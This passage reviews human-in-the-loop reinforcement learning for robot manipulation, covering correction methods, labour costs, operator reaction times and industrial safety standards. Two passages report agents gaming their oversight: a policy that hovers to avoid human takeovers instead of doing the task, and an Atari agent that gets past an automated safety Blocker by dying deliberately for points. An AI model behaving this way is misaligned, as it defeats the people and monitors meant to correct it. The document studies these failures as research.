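*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* corrects the targets directly. Its method, PACT, first looks for the stretch where the attempt went wrong. A small network learns from demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, assuming that progress in a demonstration rises evenly from 0 to 1. When an attempt succeeds with human help, the suspect stretch starts where the estimate is about to drop by more than a set margin. It ends when progress has resumed for several steps, or else just before the human takes over.

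PACT then compares the two actions at the moment of the takeover, $s_h$:

$$A = \max\big(Q(s_h,a^r)-Q(s_h,a^h),\,0\big)$$

If the critic values the robot's action above the person's, it contradicts the person's choice, and PACT lowers the targets in the suspect stretch:

$$y_t^{\text{corr}} = y_t - \omega(t)\,A$$

The weight $\omega(t)$ is 1 at the end of the stretch and smaller towards the start, where the link to the takeover is less certain. PACT also moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

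In the invented example, PACT can leave the target inflated. If the critic gives both actions a value of 0.60, $A$ is zero and the inflated target of 0.57 doesn't change. If the critic instead gives the robot's action 0.65, the target rises to about 0.62, and $A$ is 0.05 while the excess is about 0.56. Reductions over several steps can add up as the critic passes values back, but PACT corrects a wrong ranking of the two actions rather than an inflated value that they share. Like the comparison loss, it also assumes that the person's action was better.

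*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents HABC, a method that fine-tunes a VLA model by weighted imitation. Part of HABC's critic learns to predict the probability of success, $p(s)$, from the final results of episodes. This prediction would have the on-policy bias if every step in a rescued episode counted as a success, so HABC applies the final result only to the robot's own steps after the last takeover. If the robot acts for 40 steps, the person for 20 and the robot for another 20, only the last 20 steps count as a success or a failure. The same rule keeps the person's recovery from counting as a failure if the robot drops the part afterwards.

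The person's steps still serve as actions to imitate. If the attempt succeeds, they also train the other part of the critic, which estimates the number of steps left until success. HABC combines the two parts into a weight for each of the robot's actions in successful attempts:

$$g = 1+\tanh\big((1-p)\,A_v + p\,A_e\big)$$

$A_v$ measures how much the action improved the chance of success, and $A_e$ measures whether it saved or wasted time. An action that helps somewhat but is slow might have $A_v = 0.5$ and $A_e = -1$. If the chance of success is only 20%, the action's weight is 1.20 and the policy imitates it more than average, but if the chance is already 90%, the weight drops to 0.31. The policy therefore learns mainly to avoid failure early on, and to work faster later.

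The labelling rule removes the false credit, but it also leaves the bad push that jammed the card without a label. The critic can then learn that the jam is dangerous only from attempts in which nobody intervenes, and a careful operator allows few of those. *Expert Intervention Learning* instead treats a takeover as the end of the robot's attempt. This is nearly right for a jam that the robot would escape one time in ten, but far too pessimistic if a nervous operator steps in when the robot would usually have recovered.

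### Does the policy learn the task or learn to satisfy the watcher?

A policy that learns only from penalties for takeovers learns to avoid takeovers. Whether it also learns the task depends on the person who watches. In *RLIF*, Luo and colleagues derive a bound on how far such a policy can fall short of the best one:

$$V^{*}-V^{\tilde\pi} \;\le\; \min\left\{V^{*}-V^{\text{ref}},\;V^{*}-V^{\text{exp}}\right\}+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

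$V^*$ is the value of the best policy, and $V^{\tilde\pi}$ is the value of the learned policy. $V^{\text{exp}}$ is the value of the person's own control, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of the standard by which the person judges the robot. Because the bound uses the smaller of the two shortfalls from $V^*$, a person who controls the robot clumsily but judges it well can still train a good policy. The last term covers faults that the person lets pass. In it, $\delta$ is the loss in value that the person tolerates in a single action, and $\epsilon$ reflects how often the learned policy departs from the person's actions or from the standard. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.97$, the term is about 0.07.

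The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only the person's own shortfall, so the guarantee for *RLIF* is at least as good. Both bounds assume that takeovers depend on the value of the robot's actions and that the person's own way of doing the task would not trigger a takeover.

In simulation, learning depended heavily on when the expert took over. When a robot hand learned to rotate a pen, the average score was 78 if simulated experts took over in response to poor actions, but 35 if they took over at random. Performance also fell when the experts judged the actions less accurately. With a real operator, a robot using the method learned to insert a peg and unfold a cloth without any task reward, so a person's judgment of when to step in can be enough for a robot to learn from.

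The operator's standards may also include things that the task reward omits. Mo and colleagues trained a robot to press a bell and rewarded any successful press. Without the comparison loss, the policy tended to move sideways near the bell, which could tip it over. With the loss, the robot came down from above, as the operator's corrections had shown.

A policy can also avoid takeovers without completing the task. Suppose that an attempt to insert a card succeeds 80% of the time and leads to a takeover 20% of the time, while hovering above the slot never leads to a takeover. Ignoring discounting, *RLIF*'s reward averages −0.2 for trying and 0 for hovering, so the policy learns to hover. The operator can prevent this by also taking over when nothing happens. People often do so, but the algorithm can't ensure that they will.

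With a task reward, the policy earns more by trying the task than by hovering. If success earns a reward of 1 and the total penalty is 0.175, as in the earlier *Res-HIL* example, trying earns about 0.77 and hovering still earns nothing. The task reward doesn't help with faults that neither the person nor the success classifier can detect. If a card looks fully seated in the camera images but has a damaged contact underneath, the policy receives the full reward and no penalty.

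## How much robot practice and human labour do corrections save?

The direct way to measure what corrections save is to train the same robot with and without them and compare how long each run takes to reach the same success rate. In the HIL-SERL paper, Luo and colleagues removed the corrections on three tasks, but compared final success rates rather than training times. Most later papers allow corrections for nearly every method they train, so they mainly test which algorithm makes the best use of human help.

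### Training without corrections

In the runs without corrections, the robot started with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. The three tasks were inserting the memory card, using two arms to lift a car dashboard panel and press its pins into their holes, and flipping an object in a pan.

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
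| Same algorithm, 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| IBRL, 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 75% | 0% | 95% |

Corrections were decisive in the dashboard task but made no difference in the flipping task. Flipping is a weak test of corrections, though, because Luo and colleagues describe interventions in that task as challenging and undesirable, so even the full method probably used few of them. For another fast task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, they gave the robot 30 demonstrations and no corrections. It learned the task in an hour and a quarter and then succeeded in every test, so some difficult tasks can be learned without corrections.

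The last row of the table shows a different reinforcement learning method, in which a policy cloned from the demonstrations also helps to choose the actions. It closed about half of the gap between 48% and 100% on the memory card task, but did not help on the dashboard task. A better algorithm can evidently replace some human help on some tasks.

The full method probably also took less steering. Policies trained by imitation needed 8.3 seconds on average to insert the memory card. At that pace, 200 demonstrations take about 28 minutes and 20 take about three. To make up the 25-minute difference, the operator would have had to steer for nearly half of the 53 minutes that the robot moved during HIL-SERL's session. This seems unlikely, since takeovers became rarer as the policy improved.

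These results can't be converted into hours saved. A policy that succeeds 48% of the time might reach 100% with another hour of practice, or it might never get there. On the dashboard task, the saving could be a few hours or unlimited. Although 100 test attempts measure a finished policy quite precisely, they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

Leaving out the Jenga task, training took between 1 and 2.5 hours on ten of the eleven tasks. The other task, in which two arms had to thread a flexible belt over two pulleys and tighten it, took six hours. Because one person watched one robot throughout, these times also roughly estimate the human labour, not counting preparation.

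Luo and colleagues also compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections, using the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. They report an average success rate of 49.7% for imitation, but this includes two tasks where they cloned demonstrations without any corrections. On the other ten tasks, HG-DAgger averaged 54% and HIL-SERL 100%. Since human help was about equal, the gap reflects how each algorithm used it, and in particular whether the algorithm also learned from the robot's own attempts.

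### Results from shorter training

Later groups have tried to cut training time to under an hour. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned a two-armed mobile robot on three tasks: placing bread on a plate, sweeping up litter, and carrying bread from one table to another. After 25 to 40 minutes of practice per task, the average success rate rose from 39% to 75%. Intervention coverage was below 20%, so the operator steered for at most five to eight minutes per task.

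The operator spent several times as long watching the robot as correcting it, and training the starting policy had already taken more human steering than the corrections did. For the bread-placing task, the starting policy was trained on 80 demonstrations. At the finished policy's pace of about 24 seconds per attempt, these would take around half an hour to record, compared with at most five minutes of corrections.

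The average also mixes two kinds of score. Success rates rose from 50% to 95% for placing bread and from 45% to 90% for sweeping litter, with each attempt scored as either a success or a failure. In the carrying task, picking up the bread counted as half a success, and the score rose only from 22.5% to 40%. A score of 40% over 20 attempts could mean eight complete deliveries, or 16 pickups and no deliveries. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the hardware, including the arm's limited reach and wheels that stuck after long use.

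Every policy that Gong and colleagues fine-tuned received corrections from the same operator under the same instructions, so the rise from 39% to 75% doesn't measure the effect of corrections. A policy that only copied the corrections averaged 6.7%, far below the starting policy's 39%, and an adaptation of HIL-SERL averaged 42.5%, barely above the starting policy.

On the bread-placing and sweeping tasks, this adaptation succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts. Splitting the policy into one part for the wheels and one for the arms raised the total to 34, and adding the loss that teaches the critic to prefer the person's actions raised it to 37. Most of the improvement came from splitting the policy. The last three successes could easily be chance, because each condition had only 20 test attempts per task and Gong and colleagues didn't repeat the training with different random seeds.

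*Q-OIL* compares algorithms on an even smaller budget. On a real robot arm, one person supervised up to 10,000 training steps per task, or about 17 minutes of motion at ten steps a second. HIL-SERL's memory-card session was more than three times as long. The tasks were putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. *Q-OIL* reports success rates 10–50% higher than the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The shirt and peg tests had only ten attempts each, so one success changes the rate by ten percentage points. In one task, the other methods got extra training steps because they had achieved almost nothing within the original budget, which makes the comparison more favourable to them.

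The researchers also fine-tuned a VLA model on two tasks for a pair of robot arms. They compared Q-OIL with a method that combines imitation and reinforcement learning but gives no bonus for corrected steps.

| | Bag packing, Q-OIL | Bag packing, no bonus | Coffee pouring, Q-OIL | Coffee pouring, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full task completed | 50% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Steps under human control | 18.1% | 25.2% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

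In bag packing, the robot had to stretch a backpack's side pocket and push a bottle into it. The operator took over 17 times with Q-OIL and 36 times with the other method. The saving in human effort is therefore 53% when measured by the number of takeovers, but only 28% when measured by the share of steps under human control. If the two runs were equally long, each takeover lasted about 50% longer with Q-OIL. The coffee results come from ten test attempts per method, with seven successes against three.

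*ReF-HIL*, by a separate group (Luo and colleagues), tested four methods on five tasks. All four started from the same 20 demonstrations per task and had the same amount of pretraining. The table gives the success rates of three of the methods over 60 unassisted attempts per task.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
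| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cable branches | 5.0% | 0% | 95.0% |

ReF-HIL reached a success rate of 90% after 18 to 63 minutes of training, depending on the task. Its main addition is a second critic that learns from successful human experience and keeps the main critic from undervaluing the actions the second critic recommends. Without this guidance, success on the cable task fell from 95% to 46.7%. A robot can therefore learn much faster from human help if the algorithm makes better use of it.

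### Why HIL-SERL does so much worse elsewhere

HIL-SERL succeeded in every test in its own paper but almost never in *ReF-HIL*. Training time probably explains much of the difference. ReF-HIL needed about 41 minutes to reach 90% on the plug task. In its original experiments, HIL-SERL took two and a half hours on a similar task, which was to pick up a USB connector and insert it. A policy that still fails after an hour of training may succeed with another hour.

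The ranking of methods can also depend on when training stops. HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks in *ReF-HIL* but lost to it on every task in the original HIL-SERL paper. Short training runs favour imitation because it changes the policy from the first correction, while long runs favour reinforcement learning because it can improve beyond the person's skill.

Other explanations involve the people running the experiment. Each group adapts HIL-SERL to its own robot, and its operators may take over at different moments than the original developers would. Results from other groups vary widely. HIL-SERL averaged 81% in the experiments by Deng and colleagues described earlier.

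In an extreme case reported in *BEE*, HIL-SERL scored zero on two tasks, hanging a snack packet on a rack and, in simulation, placing a bowl on a plate. The operator controlled more than 90% of the steps throughout both runs because the policy never became good enough to be left alone. Such heavy intervention can prolong itself, because a critic with so little data on the policy's own actions can't improve the policy, and the operator has to keep control. HIL-SERL's developers advise against repeated long takeovers that end in success, but when the policy can't do the task and the number of episodes is fixed, the operator has few other ways to produce any successes.

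The tasks in *BEE* also last 30 to 60 seconds, while an attempt at the memory card task lasted at most ten seconds. HIL-SERL had 90 episodes on the snack task, including 20 that the operators collected before online training. The original memory card session contained at least 320 episodes.

### Matching the budgets

*BEE* shows how hard it is to give methods equal amounts of robot data, even though it takes more care over this than most papers. Each method gets 90 episodes per real-world task (45 in simulation). Methods that keep a store of human data use about 20 of these for corrections collected in advance, and the others use them for extra online practice. Without this rule, the methods that store human data would have had about 20 additional episodes that weren't counted.

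The main comparison is with RLT, which also trains a small policy on top of the same frozen VLA model. "Human control" is the share of online training steps that the operator controlled.

| Task | Before training | RLT success | RLT human control | BEE success | BEE human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 90.0% | 58.3% | 22.5% | 100% | 12.2% |
| Snack hanging | 0% | 21.7% | 62.1% | 85.0% | 17.0% |
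| Cloth aligning | 36.7% | 73.3% | 85.3% | 90.0% | 65.3% |
| Bowl placing (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 26.2% | 90.0% | 27.4% |

Equal numbers of episodes clearly didn't mean equal amounts of human help. On the snack task, the operator controlled more than three times as large a share of the steps with RLT as with BEE. These shares also leave out the 20 episodes collected in advance. If a person controlled all of those from start to finish, and all episodes were equally long, the share over the whole budget would be

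$$\frac{20 + 0.170\times 70}{90} \approx 35\% \quad\text{for BEE}, \qquad \frac{20 + 0.621\times 70}{90} \approx 71\% \quad\text{for RLT}.$$

BEE would still need less steering, but by a factor of 2 rather than 3.7. In the cloth task, the operator controlled most of the steps even with BEE, so a high final success rate doesn't mean the robot did most of the practice by itself.

The gap between methods also depends on the data budget. On phone charging, RLT scored 58.3% with the standard budget, more than 40 percentage points behind BEE. With roughly three times as much online data, RLT scored 96.7%, within about three points of BEE's result at the standard budget. RLT can therefore learn this task too, but BEE reaches a similar success rate with about a third of the practice. A fair comparison therefore needs success rates at several budgets, or the amount of practice each method needs to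 reach a fixed success rate.

A fair comparison also requires methods to have similar starting points. BEE's underlying VLA model had been fine-tuned on 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task, on top of its general pretraining, whereas HIL-SERL started with an untrained policy. *BEE* acknowledges that tens of episodes are far too few to train a policy from scratch on tasks of this length. HIL-SERL's score of zero is therefore evidence that pretraining helps, but it is weak evidence about which algorithm makes better use of corrections. An estimate of the total labour for a new task should also include the hundreds of demonstrations.

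DSRL, a baseline in *BEE*, uses the same VLA model but can't use online corrections. After its full allotment of robot practice, it averaged 42.1% across the four tasks, hardly better than the 38.8% before training, while BEE averaged 91.2%. This suggests that corrections help a lot when practice is scarce. But DSRL also learns differently, by adjusting the random noise from which the VLA model generates its actions. A cleaner test would run BEE with an operator who never takes over.

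A low intervention rate during training doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the phone charging task, DAgger had a lower reported intervention rate than BEE (7.8% against 12.2%), but copying the corrections reduced the policy's success rate from 90% to 63.3%. *BEE* warns that the intervention rates in this additional comparison aren't directly comparable across methods.

The uncertainty in these tables comes from repeated tests of a finished policy. *BEE* and *ReF-HIL* both report the spread across three batches of 20 attempts. This spread shows how precisely the tests measured the policy, but it could be small even if a second training run would produce a much worse policy. Repeating the training on a real robot takes more of the operator's time with every run, but it would still be the most useful addition to most of these studies.

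### Sharing people between robots

When one person supervises one robot, reducing the number of corrections saves little working time, because the person has to stay anyway. Larger savings require each person to supervise several robots. For a given task, the human labour is roughly

$$L = D + \frac{P}{M}\,R$$

where $D$ is the preparation time, $P$ the number of people, $M$ the number of robots they supervise and $R$ the total hours of robot practice. In a HIL-SERL session, $P/M$ is 1, so an hour of practice costs an hour of labour.

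In *HELP*, two people supervise twelve robots that are fine-tuning a VLA model, so an hour of practice on one robot takes ten minutes of human labour. This arrangement would use less labour than having one operator per robot, as long as the robots need less than six times as much practice to reach the same result. They might need more practice because each robot gets less help.

The teleoperator gives all the corrections and can steer only one robot at a time, so each of the twelve robots can be under human control for at most one twelfth of the time, or 8.3%, on average. Gong and colleagues' robot needed 15–20% early in training, and BEE's needed 12–65%. At those rates, robots would have to queue for help. Twelve robots per teleoperator is realistic only for policies that already work fairly well by themselves.

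The floor operator's resets set another limit. If an attempt lasts a minute, twelve robots need a reset about every five seconds, so slower resets would leave robots idle. This arrangement suits tasks with long attempts or quick resets.

*HELP* defines human efficiency as the improvement in success rate and throughput per unit of human labour and time. On four real-world tasks, its policies reached success rates of 80–95% and completed 1.7 to 4.2 times as many tasks in a given time as the original model. The most informative experiment holds the amount of human correction fixed and compares training on the corrections alone with training on the corrections plus useful parts of the robots' own attempts. A separate model selects these parts. It keeps stretches in which the robot makes progress or recovers from an error, and discards those in which it is idle or causes a failure.

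Adding the selected parts of the robot's own data to the corrections made the gains in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large. If corrections alone raised success by 10 percentage points, adding this data would bring the gain to 15 to 30 points. Similarly, HIL-SERL, which also learned from the robot's own attempts, was more successful than HG-DAgger. In both cases, the extra improvement required little or no additional correction.

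Some of the labour shifts to training operators and annotating recordings. *HELP* notes that a skilled teleoperator often needs weeks or months of training. The model that selects the useful parts was trained and tested on 28,167 annotated recordings. This work is done only once, so a large fleet can spread it over many tasks, but a laboratory with one robot and one task would not save enough labour to make up for it.

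The 16-robot fleet of Wang and colleagues practised eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. Some tasks took three to five minutes per attempt. The final policy averaged a 95% success rate after what they describe as a few hours of real-world interaction. If the whole fleet ran for three hours, it would log 48 robot-hours, or six per task on average. With one attendant per robot, this would also take 48 hours of labour, but with *HELP*'s staffing it would take eight. Fleet size is therefore a poor guide to human labour unless the number of supervisors is also known.

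The headline success rate reflects the combined effect of optional human takeovers, pretraining and autonomous practice. It shows that a fleet can quickly train one policy for many tasks, but not how much slower the training would have been without the takeovers.

### Do additional corrections keep helping?

To find out when further corrections stop being worthwhile, researchers could repeat the same training with corrections capped at different shares of the steps, such as 0%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The single-robot studies above don't report such an experiment. HIL-SERL's ablation compares only two levels, no corrections and as many as the operator thought necessary, and it also changes the number of demonstrations.

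Combining results from different methods would not produce a valid curve of policy performance against human control. In *BEE*, the runs with the most human control often had the worst policies, and HIL-SERL's policy failed completely with more than 90% human control. Operators have to help a bad policy more often, so poor performance causes many of the corrections, and these results don't show that corrections made the policies worse. An experiment would have to set the operator's share of control in advance to separate cause from effect.

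The closest thing to such an experiment is AutoSERL's drawer-opening experiment, described earlier, in which software made the corrections instead of a person. On that task, the robot performed best with an intermediate amount of correction, and worse when corrections stopped too early or never stopped. A person might stop correcting once the robot no longer needs help, so the result may not carry over to human corrections.

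There is better evidence that copying more human behaviour has limited value. Luo and colleagues (HIL-SERL) cloned demonstrations of object flipping and got a success rate of 47% with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200. In *ReF-HIL*, a policy learned from human data alone reached 65% on the cable task. The full method reached 90% after about 70 minutes, with no takeovers by then. A version continually pulled towards the human-derived actions reached only 45% and still needed human control for 11.3% of the steps. Each version was trained only once, but the comparison suggests that human guidance can hold a policy back once the robot can find better actions by itself.

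The value of another correction also depends on its quality. In simulation, *Q-OIL* replaced the human with partly trained policies of different skill. With a perfect supervisor, most learning methods, including those that only copy corrections, quickly reached high success rates. With the weakest supervisors, whose own success rates were 42–58%, the differences between methods were largest and Q-OIL had its biggest lead. A more sophisticated algorithm may therefore help a laboratory a lot if its operators are inexperienced, but only a little if they are experts.

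Even if every correction were equally good, each further improvement would probably take more labour. Suppose a policy drops the part in 30% of attempts and jams it in 1%, and five corrections are enough to fix either problem. At ten seconds per attempt, the operator sees five drops in about three minutes, but five jams take about 500 attempts, or 83 minutes of watching. Both fixes need the same steering time, but the second takes 30 times as much watching and raises the success rate by only one percentage point, compared with 30 for the first.

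A late correction can be as useful to the learning algorithm as an early one, since it may be the only example of how to escape a rare jam. Most of the time is spent waiting for the jam. Twelve robots would produce five jams in about seven minutes. The floor operator in *HELP* can shorten the wait further by resetting robots to situations in which the policy often fails, so that the teleoperator's next correction addresses a known weakness.

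## Does a human ready to take over make training safe?

An operator who watches for an hour to correct a few rare jams also has to keep the session safe. Training can do harm in three ways. The robot can damage itself or the parts it handles, for example by bending the pins of a circuit board. It can injure someone nearby, such as a person reaching in to reset the parts. It can finish training with a habit that causes harm later, when nobody is supervising.

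A takeover can prevent damage if the problem develops slowly enough for the operator to notice it in time. It offers little protection against injury, because people react too slowly and because the person in danger may be the operator, whose hands are then off the controls. Whether takeovers eliminate dangerous behavior depends on what the policy learns from them.

### How far the robot moves before anyone reacts

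If the operator needs a second to notice a problem and push the mouse, a gripper moving at 0.25 m/s travels 25 cm in that time, and a policy that acts ten times a second chooses ten more actions. To travel only 5 mm in that second, the gripper would have to move at 5 mm/s, and a 20 cm approach would take 40 seconds.

The one-second reaction time is an assumption, and measured reactions vary widely. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) measured when people's faces reacted to a robot's error, relative to when the error appeared to begin. On average, people reacted 0.02 seconds early, because they sometimes saw the error coming, but the standard deviation was 2.21 seconds. If the delays followed a bell curve, about one reaction in six would come more than 2.2 seconds late, after the robot had travelled at least 55 cm. Taking over also requires a hand movement,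 which these times don't include. In the video test by Zhang and colleagues, even one operator's takeover times for the same clip could differ by several seconds.

Taking control can take several seconds. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an experienced operator took over a bolt-tightening robot with a haptic device, a hand control that lets the user feel the robot's contact forces. The switch took 3 to 10 seconds from the moment the robot stopped. A robot that kept moving at 0.25 m/s would have travelled 0.75 to 2.5 m in that time. HIL-SERL's operators can switch much faster because a SpaceMouse, unlike the haptic device, doesn't have to be aligned with the robot first.

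The operator of the bolting robot completed 19 of 20 trials. In the other, the robot collided with itself and the operator didn't notice, so a quicker reaction would not have helped.

People can also hesitate. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes dancers moving close to robot arms while other participants stood by with emergency stop buttons. One of these participants was watching intently with her hand over the button when an arm neared a dancer's thigh. She pressed it and the robot froze. She said afterwards that she hadn't been sure she had pressed it properly, and that she had worried about stopping the robot while the dancer was having a great time.

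### Catastrophes with and without a supervisor

Reaction time matters less if the machine waits for the person. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this in *Trial without Error* (2017) by slowing down three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame and could replace a dangerous action with a safe one before it took effect. Whenever the person did so, the learning program, or agent, received a penalty. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

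The researchers chose a "catastrophe" for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and deaths in Road Runner fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

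These conditions were much easier than those in a robot laboratory. The person judged each action before it happened, whereas a robot's operator sees a movement only once it has begun. Saunders and colleagues also chose catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent, but when a robot drops a circuit board, the operator has no time to save it.

The Road Runner agent also got past an early version of the Blocker. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level and score more points. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen and wait in the corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not block this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training images. An automatic supervisor may therefore work well for a long time and then fail when the policy reaches a situation unlike those in the supervisor's training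 data.

### Attention when failures become rare

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend supervising as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours of the person's time. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days.

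By the same figures, the supervisor at first had to block an action about every two minutes, but would have to block only one every 22 hours with the trained agent working at the same pace. The formula assumes that the person stays equally attentive, which seems unlikely. However, there is little direct evidence from robot training, because the reaction and takeover studies above didn't compare operators early and late in a long session.

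Some evidence suggests that human supervisors make serious labeling mistakes even in a short session. After the early Blocker failed in Road Runner, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the human labels and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The supervisors had made these errors even though they were two of the researchers and the game ran slowly to help them.

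A person supervising several robots is more likely to miss something. If one person looks at each of twelve robots in turn for two seconds, each robot goes unwatched for 22 seconds at a time, long enough for 220 actions at ten per second. Robot-gated systems avoid this by calling the person when help is needed, but safety then depends on the robot detecting the danger. Saunders and colleagues point out that such a system must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. The risk estimates and progress triggers described earlier do not guarantee this.

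### Safeguards that act faster than a person

HIL-SERL's spring-like controller runs 1,000 times a second, a hundred times as often as the policy. Leaving out two correction terms, its force is

$$F = k_p e + k_d \dot e$$

where $e$ is the distance between the gripper and its target, $\dot e$ is how fast that distance changes, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are the stiffness and damping. With $e$ capped at $\Delta$, the force can't exceed

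$$k_p\Delta + 2k_d\Delta f$$

where $f$ is the control frequency. With an invented stiffness of 2,000 N/m and a limit of 1 cm, the first term is 20 N, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. In a slow, steady push, this is essentially the whole force. The second term covers the extreme case in which the distance jumps from one limit to the other within a single cycle. If $k_d$ is 90 N·s/m, that term is 1,800 N. A real arm would hardly ever come close to this, but the formula guarantees much less than the 20 N suggests.

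The distance limit also doesn't cover every task, because Luo and colleagues let the policy command forces directly when flipping an object and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. A push of 20 N may be harmless to the robot but still crack a connector.

Other safeguards work independently of the policy. Software can refuse targets outside a permitted area, and a force sensor can trigger a stop, as on the bolting robot. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) tested cameras that stop a robot when someone enters a high-risk zone. Average stopping times were below 85.8 milliseconds, the calculated worst-case time to a collision. The measurement began when the system sent its warning, so it excludes the time needed to detect the person.

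| Response | Delay | Maximum travel at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle of the low-level controller | 1 ms | 0.25 mm |
| Camera-triggered stop, after detection | under 85.8 ms | 2.1 cm |
| Stop by cutting the power (reference value) | 400 ms | 10 cm |
| Person reacting, before the robot begins to stop | 1 s (assumed) | 25 cm |

Cutting the power is slower because the camera system instead holds the arm in place with the motors. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 generally requires emergency stops to cut the power, either immediately or after a controlled stop. *Physical AI* (2026) notes an exception when keeping the power on prevents other hazards, such as a gripper dropping a heavy part, provided that the system monitors the standstill.

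An enabling switch is a handheld device with three positions, and the robot can move only while the person holds it in the middle one. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing hard in fright. If someone using only a SpaceMouse walks away, the policy keeps running. The switch doesn't guarantee that the person is paying attention, though, since they can hold it while looking elsewhere.

### What the robot safety standard requires

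Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, covers the robot itself, including its stops, speed monitoring and motion limits (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the complete installation with its tools and workpieces, as well as functional testing and programming (ISO, 2025). Its definition of an industrial environment includes laboratories closed to the public, so a university's robot arm can fall within its scope. Robots that the public can use, such as household robots, are outside that scope.

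IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists an emergency stop, a protective stop triggered by safety devices and a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s among the mandatory functions. An enabling switch is required under certain conditions. The default reliability level for a protective stop is "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, but neither the human operator nor the learned policy has such a rating.

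OSHA (1987), the US workplace safety regulator, already cited the 250 mm/s limit as the recommended maximum speed while someone programs a robot. The reaction example uses the same speed, so even a robot moving at the permitted "slow" speed travels 25 cm before an operator with a one-second reaction time responds.

The safety rules depend on the robot's operating mode. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a lockable selector for automatic operation, manual operation at reduced speed and manual operation at high speed. Online reinforcement learning doesn't fit these modes well, because a person and the policy alternate in controlling the arm. The periods when the policy is in control probably count as automatic operation. OSHA's technical manual, which follows the 2012 US standard, requires all safeguards to be active in that mode and the operator to have no access to hazards. ANSI reports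 that a new US edition, aligned with the 2025 international standard, replaced the 2012 one in October 2025.

A person who resets parts within the robot's reach therefore needs more protection than a colleague at the mouse. The robot can be at a standstill, or the installation can be designed for people and robots to share the space. One such design slows or stops the robot when someone comes too close. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* gives the minimum distance as

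$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ and $S_r$ are the distances the person and the robot cover while the system reacts, and $S_s$ is the robot's stopping distance. $C$ allows for a body part reaching into the monitored zone before the sensor responds, and the last two terms cover errors in locating the person and the robot. If someone walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 0.25 m/s, the first two terms add up to 18.5 cm for a sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds and 1.85 m for a human supervisor who needs one second. The calculation must also use the worst-case reaction time, which nobody can state for a tired operator.

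Another design limits the robot's power so that contact doesn't injure anyone. IBF Solutions explains that the standard sets different limits for clamping a body part and for pushing it. The standard also limits pressure from sharp edges, so an arm that uses little force can still be dangerous if the policy is learning to use a screwdriver.

These precautions matter because a training session resembles the situations in which robots have often hurt people. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies indicating that many robot accidents happen during installation, programming, testing and maintenance rather than normal operation. In one example, a robot moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker. Possible causes include not having an enabling switch and not knowing what movements to expect. The second also applies to training, since nobody knows exactly how a robot will move next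 while its policy is still learning.

### What robot papers report about damage

Robot-arm papers often present human supervision as a way to make exploration safer, but their main results seldom measure safety. Luo and colleagues argue that training didn't damage the delicate components of the computer their robot practised on, because it booted up after the finished policies had assembled it. They report success rates, training times and the time per attempt in their main results, and intervention rates in their learning curves. None of these measures how often the robot hit something hard or dropped a part.

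*UniIntervene++* compares success and human intervention rates in its main results, but doesn't count how often the system cuts short an unassisted test period for safety, which it can do. Chen and colleagues saw more collisions with HIL-SERL than with their own method, but the two methods started from very different policies, so this comparison doesn't isolate the supervisor's effect either.

Much of the missing information is already in the logs. HIL-SERL records forces at every step for most tasks, and so does the robot used by Mo and colleagues. Both groups could report the peak force in each episode and the number of steps in which the force exceeded a chosen limit. They would need to record breakages and stops separately.

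Even a session without any damage is limited evidence. HIL-SERL's memory card session contained at least 320 episodes. If none of 320 independent episodes caused damage, the true rate could still be as high as

$$\frac{3}{320} \approx 0.9\%$$

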